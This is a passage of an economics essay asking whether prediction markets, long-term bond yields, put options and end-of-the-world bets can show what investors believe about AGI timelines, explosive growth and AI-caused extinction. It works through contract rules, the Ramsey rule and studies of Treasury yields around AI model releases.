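A price of 20 cents then means that 20% of traders think the chance is above 20%. If those traders all put it just above 20% and the rest put it at zero, the average belief is about 4%. If they are all certain the event will happen and the rest put the chance just under 20%, the average is about 36%. In general, the average lies between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price in dollars.

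Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that few people stake everything they have. They showed that if traders size their bets by the Kelly criterion, and wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the average belief. For many other attitudes to risk, the price is usually close to that average.

Suppose 30 of 100 equally rich traders think an event has a 60% chance, and the other 70 think it has a 2% chance. Manski's traders produce a price of 30 cents, while Kelly bettors produce 19.4 cents, which matches the average belief. But if the exchange lets each trader hold only the same small number of contracts, the sceptics want to sell more than twice as many as the believers can buy, and the price drops to 2 cents.

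Wolfers and Zitzewitz better describe how sensible people bet, so their result is a fair guide to a heavily traded contract that settles next month. It does not carry over to the nine-year contract, because they too leave out the cost of waiting. That cost changes who trades, and the average belief among the remaining traders may be far from the average among informed people.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

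A prediction market contract needs a rule for deciding whether the event happened. The AGI contracts depend on an announcement by OpenAI, so a trader who correctly expects human-level AI by 2029 loses if another lab builds it or if OpenAI avoids the word "AGI". OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be careful about declaring AGI. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration.

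Polymarket's version also accepts a consensus of credible reporting as a source, and ClearMarket notes that its rules do not specify which source takes precedence if they conflict. Proposers submit an outcome, and if someone disputes it, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. A slightly stronger statement could start a dispute, which the voters would have to settle by interpreting his wording.

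Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the terms for a contract on whether a leading lab will pause AI development, has the opposite problem. A pause counts if it affects "any model" or any other AI research, provided the reason is safety. A lab that stopped one small training run for a week might qualify, so the price would be weak evidence of whether labs will slow down in the way most people care about. When missing data or some other problem leaves the outcome unclear, Kalshi can divide the money between the two sides as it thinks fair.

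Leaderboard contracts have clearer rules, but they can still surprise traders. Polymarket's contracts pay based on which company has the top model, while Kalshi's pay based on whether a named model ranks first. For October 2026, Polymarket's contract settled for Google, but every Kalshi contract settled No because none of the three models Kalshi listed came first.

The contracts on Anthropic's listing show how much the definition of valuation can matter. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and 6.5% to the band below. At the first day's close, the company was worth $1.30 trillion counting only issued shares, which falls in the lower band, or $1.6 trillion including options and similar claims, which falls in the higher one. If that close decides the contract, traders who predicted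 the share price correctly could still lose by using the wrong share count.

### Small markets

The same contract shows how thin trading raises traders' costs. Traders had exchanged only $319,365 on the value of a company worth over a trillion dollars. Buying Yes on all seven value bands cost $1.115, although at most one could pay $1. A trader with a small edge would have lost it to the gap between buying and selling prices.

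Exchanges also watch large positions. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, an early set of terms for its top-model contracts, sets an "accountability level" of 25,000 contracts per member. Kalshi replaced fixed limits with these levels in late 2024. A trader who exceeds one may have to explain the position and stop adding to it. If the sceptic bought 25,000 of the nine-year contracts, they would tie up $20,000 and earn $2,500 on average. That is less than $300 a year, too little to justify paying an analyst to study AI.

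Small markets attract people who already know the answer. The Information described four Polymarket accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Such trades make prices more accurate just before a release, but other traders may expect to lose to insiders and stay away. Insiders also have much less of an advantage on a question about 2035.

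### Futures on computing power

Some exchanges want to let people trade the price of computing power, AI's main input. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange company CME planned futures on the hourly cost of renting two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, and the two sides put down only a fraction of its value as margin. Traders would no longer have to tie up 80 cents for nine years, but they would again face margin calls.

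The launch was delayed. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that CME would not have approval by early October, and the regulator extended its review to 9 November. Other exchanges were still seeking permission for similar contracts on 18 November (Srinivasan 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). CME had complained in August about the long review because Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

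A valuation pessimist can sell these futures to bet that chips will become cheaper to rent, for instance because companies have built too many data centres. A company that rents out 10,000 chips around the clock loses about $88 million a year for every dollar the hourly price per chip falls. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) notes that such companies and their lenders could use the futures as insurance, although the index may not match the rates they charge.

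Transformation optimists have less use for them. Rapid progress could raise demand for chips, but it could also make the same work possible with fewer chips, as investors feared after DeepSeek's announcement. Rents for an old chip such as the H100 can also fall during a boom as better chips replace it.

### How far ahead the prices are useful

Disagreements about outcomes a few months away are worth trading on. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (August 2026) compared two forecasts of whether Anthropic would lead a coding benchmark at the end of the year: Kalshi's price of nearly 60 cents and an eight-member panel's median estimate of 35%. A trader who trusted the panel could buy No for about 40 cents and expect an average payout of 65 cents four months later, a gain of over 60%. Interest matters little over four months, and a public leaderboard determines the outcome.

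If a contract on an event trades at 20 cents and positions earn no interest, a sceptic betting against the event has to think its chance is below 17% to beat the bond over one year, and below 10% over three. Beyond about five years and eight months, the sceptic can't beat the bond even if certain the event won't happen. Interest on positions extends the useful range, perhaps to the three or four years that Kalshi's AGI contracts already cover, but only for traders with strong opinions and small sums. Prices for model rankings, releases and listings deserve some trust within about a year of settlement. A low price on an AI event in the 2030s would be weak evidence that anyone thinks it could happen.

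Longer-range questions do trade on sites where traders give up no interest by waiting. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after, according to The Information. But they also lose no real money if they are wrong.

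## Can a forecast of explosive growth be traded through interest rates?

Investors who expect AI to cause explosive growth can bet on it by shorting long-term government bonds, but they may be betting in the wrong direction. Economic theory suggests that faster growth should raise interest rates, which would lower bond prices. Since late 2022, however, bond prices have tended to rise when AI labs released new models.

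Bonds avoid several problems of event contracts. The US government has sold many trillions of dollars of them, so a trader can bet millions without moving the price, and some have 30 years to run. Nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and it does not matter which lab builds it. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays it. When the price falls, the yield rises, because a new buyer gets the same payments for less money.

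### Why growth should raise interest rates

The argument is about the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year. Lending a dollar moves some of their spending to next year, when they will be slightly richer and need it slightly less, so they will want some interest in return.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who spends c. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. People are also a little impatient, and ρ is the yearly interest they would want even if they did not expect to get richer. If their spending grows at a rate g, they are just willing to lend at a real interest rate r when

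1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates, this is close to r = ρ + γg, the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues set ρ to 1% and γ to 1, so growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% would raise next year's spending to $65,000 and the interest rate to 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

If the interest rate stayed at 3% while everyone expected 30% growth, almost everyone would want to borrow against their future income, and almost nobody would want to lend. The rate would have to rise until enough people were willing to postpone spending.

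A risk of extinction should raise interest rates, because lenders who may not live to spend their repayment value it less. If humanity has a chance d of dying out each year, the rule becomes roughly r = ρ + d + γg. With ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the real interest rate would be about 14%. There is little direct evidence about how extinction risk affects interest rates, but people respond to their own risk of dying. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Optimists who expect AI to transform the economy and pessimists who expect a catastrophe should therefore both expect higher rates, though the pessimists may not live to spend any profits from betting on them.

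Uncertainty about explosive growth makes its effect on interest rates much smaller. Someone who expects 2% growth for thirty years would pay 41 cents now for a bond that repays $1 at the end. If growth jumps to 30% after ten years, they will be so rich by then that the bond is worth only about a third of a cent to them. If they think the two futures are equally likely, they would pay the average, about 21 cents. An even chance of explosive growth would therefore raise the thirty-year rate from 3% to 5.4%, while certainty would raise it to 21%.

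A bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which money is still scarce, because that is when its payments are worth most to its owner. As a rule of thumb, if investors see a chance p of explosive growth well before a T-year bond matures, its yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/T. For a 30-year bond, a 20% chance adds only about 0.7 percentage points.

### What low rates showed in 2023

The 30-year American real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues used a more detailed version of the rule to calculate how much higher the 30-year rate would be if investors believed various forecasts of transformative AI.

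| Forecast | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The 45% forecast is close to one that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2022. The rise hardly depends on whether people expect AI to go well. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would end humanity from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

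They concluded that investors either did not think transformative AI was likely within 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong. They considered the first a reasonable reading, and were most confident that investors had rejected timelines of less than ten years.

Bond yields are weaker evidence against moderate forecasts. Without any AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, compared with the actual 1.6%, so its error is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The 30-year real rate also rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Bond yields at the time could rule out that most investors expected transformative AI within a decade, but not show whether they thought it had a 2% or a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years.

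The theory also requires that growth move interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same period. For some countries it uses inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For a larger group, drawn from 89 countries, it subtracts forecast inflation from ordinary interest rates. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were about 0.6 points higher in the first group and 0.2 points higher in the second. When forecasts changed, real rates tended to move in the same direction, by about half a point for each point of growth.

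However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other forces usually matter more. No country in the data expected growth near 30%. If rates still rose half a point for each point of expected growth at that level, explosive growth would raise them by about 15 points instead of 28.

Low rates also do not show that investors doubt AI's abilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Economists in a survey covered by InvestmentNews (*Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*) were confident that AI would become much more capable, but their median forecast was 2.5% growth a year through 2030. An investor who agrees with them has no reason to expect high interest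 rates.

### The bond trade and the cost of waiting

A trader who expects real yields to rise can borrow a long-term inflation-linked bond and sell it. The 30-year real yield was about 2.5% in late 2025. At that yield, a bond that pays $2.50 a year for 30 years and then returns $100 costs $100, with every payment rising in line with consumer prices. If the yield jumps to 5%, the bond is worth

2.50 × (1 − 1.05^−30)/0.05 + 100 × 1.05^−30 = $61.57

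and the short seller makes about $38.

Waiting costs the short seller money, because they have to pay the bond's lender $2.50 a year and earn only short-term interest on the sale proceeds. The table assumes this interest is 1.5% a year after inflation, and leaves out fees.

| What happens to the 30-year real yield | Profit or loss per $100 of bonds |
|---|---|
| It rises to 5% at once | +$38 |
| It stays at 2.5% for ten years, then rises to 5% | +$20 |
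| It is still 2.5% after ten years | −$11 |
| It falls to 1% at once | −$39 |

Waiting ten years costs the trader about $11 in interest. A rise in the yield also earns the trader less by then, because the bond has only 20 years left and the higher yield applies to fewer payments. A trader who keeps $40 in reserve to survive a fall in the yield to 1% would earn only about 4% a year on top of interest if the yield rose after ten years.

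The trader also needs other investors to become much more confident in explosive growth. By the rule of thumb above, a rise in the yield from 2.5% to 5% means that investors now see about a 50% chance of explosive growth well before the bond matures. If their estimate rises only from 0% to 20%, the yield rises to about 3.3%, and a trader who has waited ten years for it roughly breaks even.

Chow and colleagues estimated that if interest rates rose three percentage points, owners of US government bonds would lose about $2 trillion, roughly half of it on bonds with more than ten years left. They doubted that professional investors would overlook so much money. For small investors, they suggested funds that bet against Treasury bonds, including one that aims for minus three times the bonds' daily return. They estimated that this fund would gain 162% from the same rise in rates, assuming it was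 sudden. Because such a fund resets its position every day, it would lose about three-quarters of its value over a decade in which bond prices had a volatility of 15% a year and ended where they began.

The other way to bet on higher rates is to borrow for a long time at a fixed rate. If a person who spends $50,000 a year borrows $100,000 for 30 years at 2.5% after inflation, the yearly payment is about $4,800, nearly a tenth of their spending. If their spending grows by 2% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year, the payment will be about 2% of it after fifteen years. They gain from the loan even if investors never change their minds, and a fixed-rate mortgage has no margin calls. However, households pay higher interest rates than the government does, and few lenders will make large loans for decades without collateral such as a house.

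### Who would push the yield up?

Many readers of the 2023 essay doubted that investors would ever put enough money behind its argument. One commenter explained that Jane Street, which employs many people interested in AI, does not make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. An employee who believed in the essay's bet would have to leave and find a backer with hundreds of millions of dollars.

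The biggest owners of long-term bonds often have little freedom to sell. Pension funds buy them to match the pensions they will owe, and banks hold government bonds partly to satisfy regulators. A pension manager who sold bonds because of an AI forecast would gain little personally if the forecast came true, and could lose their job if it did not.

A professional bond trader who bets on rising yields looks foolish if yields don't rise within a year or two, so each trader has a reason to wait for others to bet first, as in Dow and Gorton's arbitrage chains. A trader who expects a sudden catastrophe has a further reason not to bet, because they wouldn't receive a bonus for being right.

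Chow and colleagues had already conceded that yields might never rise if the catastrophe came overnight. Another commenter thought growth would more likely speed up before any disaster, giving yields time to rise. This is a good reply to the worry about sudden extinction, but it does not help a trader whose employer judges results every year.

Other commenters pointed out that interest rates are hard to predict, even for someone who knows what will happen in the world. In January 2020, a trader certain that a pandemic was coming would still have had to guess how governments, central banks and savers would respond. Few would have predicted both the fall in real yields that followed and their steep rise in 2022.

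The most important objection is about who would benefit. Investors care about their own future spending, and many might fear that AI will make a small group rich and everyone else poorer. Suppose an investor sees a 70% chance of being a thousand times richer in thirty years and a 30% chance of having half as much as today. With the same γ and ρ as before, they would accept a real interest rate of 2.7%, less than the 3% they would want with steady growth of 2%. They would accept the lower rate because a safe bond would be so valuable to them in the bad case that this outweighs the effect of enormous growth in the good case.

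Chow and colleagues replied in their essay that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so the rate would depend mostly on the people who expect to gain. They also thought growth of 30% a year was impossible without benefits for the whole economy. But one of them later accepted that low rates could reflect some chance of transformative AI together with a smaller chance of a new dark age.

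Their 2023 paper lists two further cases in which growth would not raise rates. If AI creates products so attractive that people always want more money to buy them, extra money keeps its value even for the very rich. And if people care only about how they compare with others, growth that enriches everybody equally gives them no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The Ramsey rule depends on how much less an extra dollar will be worth, and growth statistics measure this only indirectly.

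### What yields did around AI releases

Someone who shorted a 30-year inflation-linked bond when the essay appeared had made a substantial profit by late 2025, because the yield had risen from 1.6% to about 2.5% and the price had fallen by roughly a sixth. But there is little sign that AI caused the rise. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

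Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for AI's effect more directly. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, then did the same with 15 days. News unrelated to AI also moves yields, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many releases unless it tends to coincide with them.

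Treasury yields fell around the release of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. It usually began 10 to 15 days beforehand, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. A drop of 0.1 points raises the price of a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity by about 2%, so a short seller would have lost about $2 on every $100 of such bonds.

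There are only thirty releases, sixteen of them in 2025, and many overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests that work with small samples. One, a permutation test, replaces the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each year. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that labs do not time their releases systematically.

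The time-shift test keeps the gaps between releases unchanged and slides the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for one lab's release prompting another's, but assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also leaves out releases after early July 2025, because the shifts require later data.

They then separated good news about AI progress from bad news, using the forecasting website Metaculus. Its users predict when someone will announce the first AI system that meets a fixed list of criteria for being "general". The median predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the table gives the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect.

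| Test | All 30 releases | 17 with good news | 13 with bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 days either side | 1% | below 1% | 83% |
| Shifted yields, 15 days either side | 7% | 4% | 67% |
| Random dates, 30 days either side | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| Shifted yields, 30 days either side | 21% | 15% | 81% |

The evidence is good over 15 days and much weaker over 30, since more unrelated news enters the longer window. This remains true after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Yields around good-news releases still fell when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, so the result does not depend on a single unusual release, such as GPT-4's, which came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. However, some of these results were no longer statistically significant. Yields also fell in each part of the period, and the fall persisted after controlling for economic surprises,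 stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

Shares did not show the same pattern, as neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved unusually overall around the releases. This is surprising if investors were learning about the profits of AI companies, but less so if they were revising their views about the whole economy.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a similar result using only the three days around each release, which leaves less room for other news. They used 26 release dates up to September 2025. The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell by about one percentage point in total on the 75 trading days in these windows, and rose by about 2.6 points on all other days since January 2020. A trader who was short ten-year bonds only around AI releases would have lost roughly 9%. The statistical evidence is borderline, since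 a fall this large would happen by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

Long-term yields include a reward for the risk of holding bonds for many years, so a lower yield does not always mean that investors expect lower interest rates. To separate the two, Christensen and Rudebusch used four models to estimate the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Their estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. Yet between their low point in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, the estimates rose by more than a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch call this rise a puzzle, since news about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of it and news from the Federal Reserve explained none.

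The bond trade has therefore made money for reasons that nobody has identified, and lost money on the days when AI news was most concentrated. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, from company results and their own use of it, which studies of release dates cannot detect. Some of the unexplained rise could be due to AI, but there is no good evidence for this.

### Why good news might lower yields

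In the Ramsey rule, a lower real interest rate means lower expected growth or a lower chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, for lower growth expectations alone to explain the fall in rates, each AI model release would have had to reduce expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. If investors had expected 2% growth when ChatGPT appeared, they would now expect only about 0.5%. Andrews and Farboodi find a decline of that size implausible.

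The alternative is that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited wealth for all, by about 0.1 percentage points. But a lower chance would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, since both would be worthless after such an event. Their prices moved differently, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Commentary on an earlier version of the paper took the falling yields as evidence that investors do not believe in transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi draw nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that investors would not change what they pay for government bonds after a model release unless they took large economic effects seriously. Investors might expect higher growth and still accept lower yields for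 any of three reasons.

The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which the benefits of AI go to people who own risky assets. According to his summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

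Suppose, in a simplified example, that workers expect AI to reduce their wages and so force them to spend 1% less each year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, they are willing to lend at a real rate of 0%. Shareholders expect to get much richer and would like to borrow at that rate, but lenders' limits and the risk of holding shares stop them from borrowing enough to push it up. The workers therefore determine the interest rate, even though total spending is growing fast. Chow and colleagues assume the reverse, that the wealthy winners would have the most influence on rates.

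Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, emphasises saving instead. Rich households save a larger part of their income than poor ones. Suppose that AI moves $500 billion a year from workers who save 5% of it to shareholders who save 40%. Total saving rises by $175 billion a year, and lenders have to accept lower interest rates. In Caballero's model, the lower rates support high share prices and more investment in AI. Everyone's spending can still grow, so this explanation does not require workers to become poorer.

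Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the government more likely to repay its debts without trouble, so investors would accept a lower yield. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that better expectations for public finances and more saving as a precaution could lower interest rates in the medium term, even if AI raises growth in the long run.

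The evidence for the public-finance explanation is limited. If it were right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around good-news releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. The explanation also works mainly through the extra return investors require for holding government debt, so it does not explain the fall in the natural rate that Christensen and Rudebusch estimated. It could still explain part of the larger fall in yields.

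Greater uncertainty about growth could also make people save more, which would lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that this uncertainty played little part in the falls in rates around releases. Even with a lot of this cautious saving, interest rates rise moderately in a 2026 model described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has suggested that AI will keep inflation low by cutting production costs, which might lead investors to expect the Fed to set lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for this view in surveys of forecasters' inflation expectations, or for the cautious-saving explanation in saving rates.

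None of these explanations fits every result. In particular, yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even the bad-news releases were encouraging in other ways. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 1.3 points on average around good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the others.

Like Andrews and Farboodi, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which customers can use only through the developer. But he also found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, such as those of Meta and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run. This difference may help to decide between the explanations, because wide access to AI should reduce the profits of a few owners and spread the gains among more people, so Maresca's and Caballero's arguments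 would apply less and the Ramsey rule more. However, fewer labs released leading open-weight models, and these releases may have differed in other ways, as DeepSeek's did by raising doubts about demand for chips.

If the distribution of gains does determine whether yields rise or fall, a transformation optimist must correctly forecast both growth and who benefits from it to profit in the bond market. An optimist who expects AI to enrich almost everybody would short long-term bonds, while one who expects the same growth but thinks most of the gains will go to a few shareholders would buy them. If both groups trade in similar amounts, their orders cancel out, and the yield could stay near 2.5% however many optimists there are.

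## Can someone who expects an AI catastrophe profit from being right?

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can profit if other investors get scared before it happens, or if people survive it and still need money. A bet that pays only after everyone is dead is worthless. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks most bad outcomes would come with enough warning for investors to profit. He suspects that people who fear AI but don't bet on a market crash don't fully believe what they say.

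### The challenge to short the market

Pessimists had told Cowen that nobody can short the apocalypse. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that they could bet on the early signs of trouble and send the winnings to Somalia in the few years left before the catastrophe.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he was more specific, saying that pessimists should keep most of their savings in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. If it doesn't, they lose the money spent on the options, as they would with insurance they didn't need.

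Such puts are fairly cheap. Suppose they give the right to sell a share index at 70% of today's price in a year. At a volatility of 30% and an interest rate of 4%, the Black–Scholes price is about $1.06 per $100 of shares, so $10,000 buys puts on about $940,000 of shares. If the index has halved when they expire, they pay about $189,000. The holder may also be able to sell them at a profit before then. If the index drops 20% in three months and traders come to expect a volatility of 50%, the puts are worth seven times what they cost.

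Someone who thinks the index has at least a 5.5% chance of halving each year, or about 43% over ten years, can expect to profit on average by buying put options every year that pay only if it halves. Someone who thinks the chance is smaller may still have reason to buy them as insurance, just as people insure their houses even though they lose money on average.

Many catastrophe pessimists don't expect a crash, though. Cowen's 2026 post quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks shorting is a terrible idea because AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, and pointless if AI kills everyone, which he thinks it might. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend call options on the whole market. He argues that the opposite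 of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble.

Expecting doom is also not in itself a reason to own fewer shares. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts an essay that works this out with a standard model of saving. With one risky asset, the model's best proportion of savings to hold in shares is

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility and γ measures dislike of risk. If shares beat the interest rate by 5% a year, σ is 20% and γ is 3, the answer is 42%. The chance of extinction doesn't appear in the formula. It makes people save less, because they may not live to spend their savings, but they divide what they do save in the same way. This assumes that share prices don't fall on the way to the disaster, which is exactly what Cowen disputes.

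Cowen replies that long positions reveal little about a person's beliefs, because they earn a normal return even if the belief is wrong. He is right that owning Nvidia doesn't distinguish someone who fears AI from someone who merely likes chipmakers. Yglesias admits that this is a little embarrassing for the worried side.

### Why prices can't reveal the chance of extinction

Economists write the price of any asset as the average, over possible futures, of what the asset pays multiplied by the *stochastic discount factor*, M. M is how much investors today value one unit of consumption in a given future, and it is higher in futures where people are poorer.

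Finance theory usually assumes that M is always above zero. If M were zero in some future, a claim that paid only in that future would cost nothing, so an investor could get a chance of a payment for free. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction breaks this assumption, because M is zero once humanity is extinct. A claim that pays only then is therefore worthless.

Extinction risk does affect the prices of other assets, but it lowers all payments due on the same date by the same proportion. If two assets pay Y and Y′ on that date, the ratio of their prices is

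V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

where E[… | M > 0] is the average over only those futures in which money still has value. The chance of extinction appears in both prices and cancels out.

Suppose a bond pays $1 in ten years, and a share pays $3 after an AI boom and $1 otherwise. If humanity survives, there is a 50% chance of a boom. M is 0.5 after a boom, when people are richer, and 1 otherwise.

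| Chance of extinction within ten years | Price of the bond | Price of the share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.75 | $1.25 | 1.67 |
| 20% | $0.60 | $1.00 | 1.67 |
| 50% | $0.38 | $0.63 | 1.67 |

The price of shares relative to bonds therefore doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. The bond's price does change with that likelihood, but it could also drop to 60 cents if investors became more impatient or expected to be richer. To infer a probability from the bond's price, an economist needs a theory of how much people value future money if they survive, such as the one behind Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates.

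An event contract on extinction would have the same problem. The No side pays $1 in every future where anyone can spend it, so a pessimist and a sceptic would both value it like a government bond.

A pessimist can, however, bet on events that affect survival. Suppose a pessimist sees a 10% chance of a long moratorium on AI development, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one and a 40% chance without. Humanity then survives with a moratorium in 9% of futures and without one in 36%. Since a moratorium happens in a fifth of the futures where the pessimist is alive to spend the money, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth up to 20 cents to them, before interest. If many traders reasoned this way, the price would overstate the chance of a moratorium.

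### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A sceptic can also pay the pessimist now and collect later if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth by then, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world. The debt passes to heirs.

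Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and must repay R dollars after T years if the world survives. Let r be the yearly return, after inflation, that this person would want for postponing spending if extinction were impossible. The bet is worthwhile if the chance of extinction, p, satisfies

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is about 13. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet Caplan made with Greg Colburn in 2026. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030, so T is a little under four.

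| Return wanted for waiting | Break-even chance of extinction, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of extinction, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The pessimist gains only by spending the money before the catastrophe. If Yudkowsky had invested the $100 at 2.5% after inflation, he would have about $138 in 2030 and owe $200. If the world had ended by then, the $138 would be useless to him.

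The economist Scott Sumner commented under the 2017 post that the bet was just a loan, because nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. Caplan saw it similarly, as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. A pessimist who can borrow elsewhere at a lower rate is better off doing so, and the bet is then useful only as a public record.

The bet is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He wrote in the comments that it did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and Yudkowsky hoped, half-jokingly, to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

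The sums are small partly because the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay. If the pessimist set the repayment aside as collateral, they would give up $200 to receive $100. Caplan also made a bet that either side could collect on if they won. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the philanthropic researcher Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, for better or worse. This tests a belief in transformative AI, but not in extinction.

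### Borrowing to enjoy the final years

Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left, as he thinks they should. But the gain from borrowing this way is surprisingly small.

Suppose someone will earn $100,000 a year for 40 years and thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending in exactly ten years. They can borrow without interest, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when they spend twice as much. Their best plan is to spend $160,000 a year for ten years, then $80,000 a year if they are still alive. Compared with living on their income each year, this benefits them about as much as spending 5.6% more every year. If the chance is 10%, their best plan is to spend $108,000 and then $97,000, and the benefit falls to about 0.1%.

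The first plan requires a $600,000 loan with nothing due for ten years, which no lender would offer without interest. A pessimist who is wrong also has to live on less for thirty years or go bankrupt. The practical version is to save less for retirement, but neither Caplan nor other investors could see that someone was doing this.

### Selling before others become afraid

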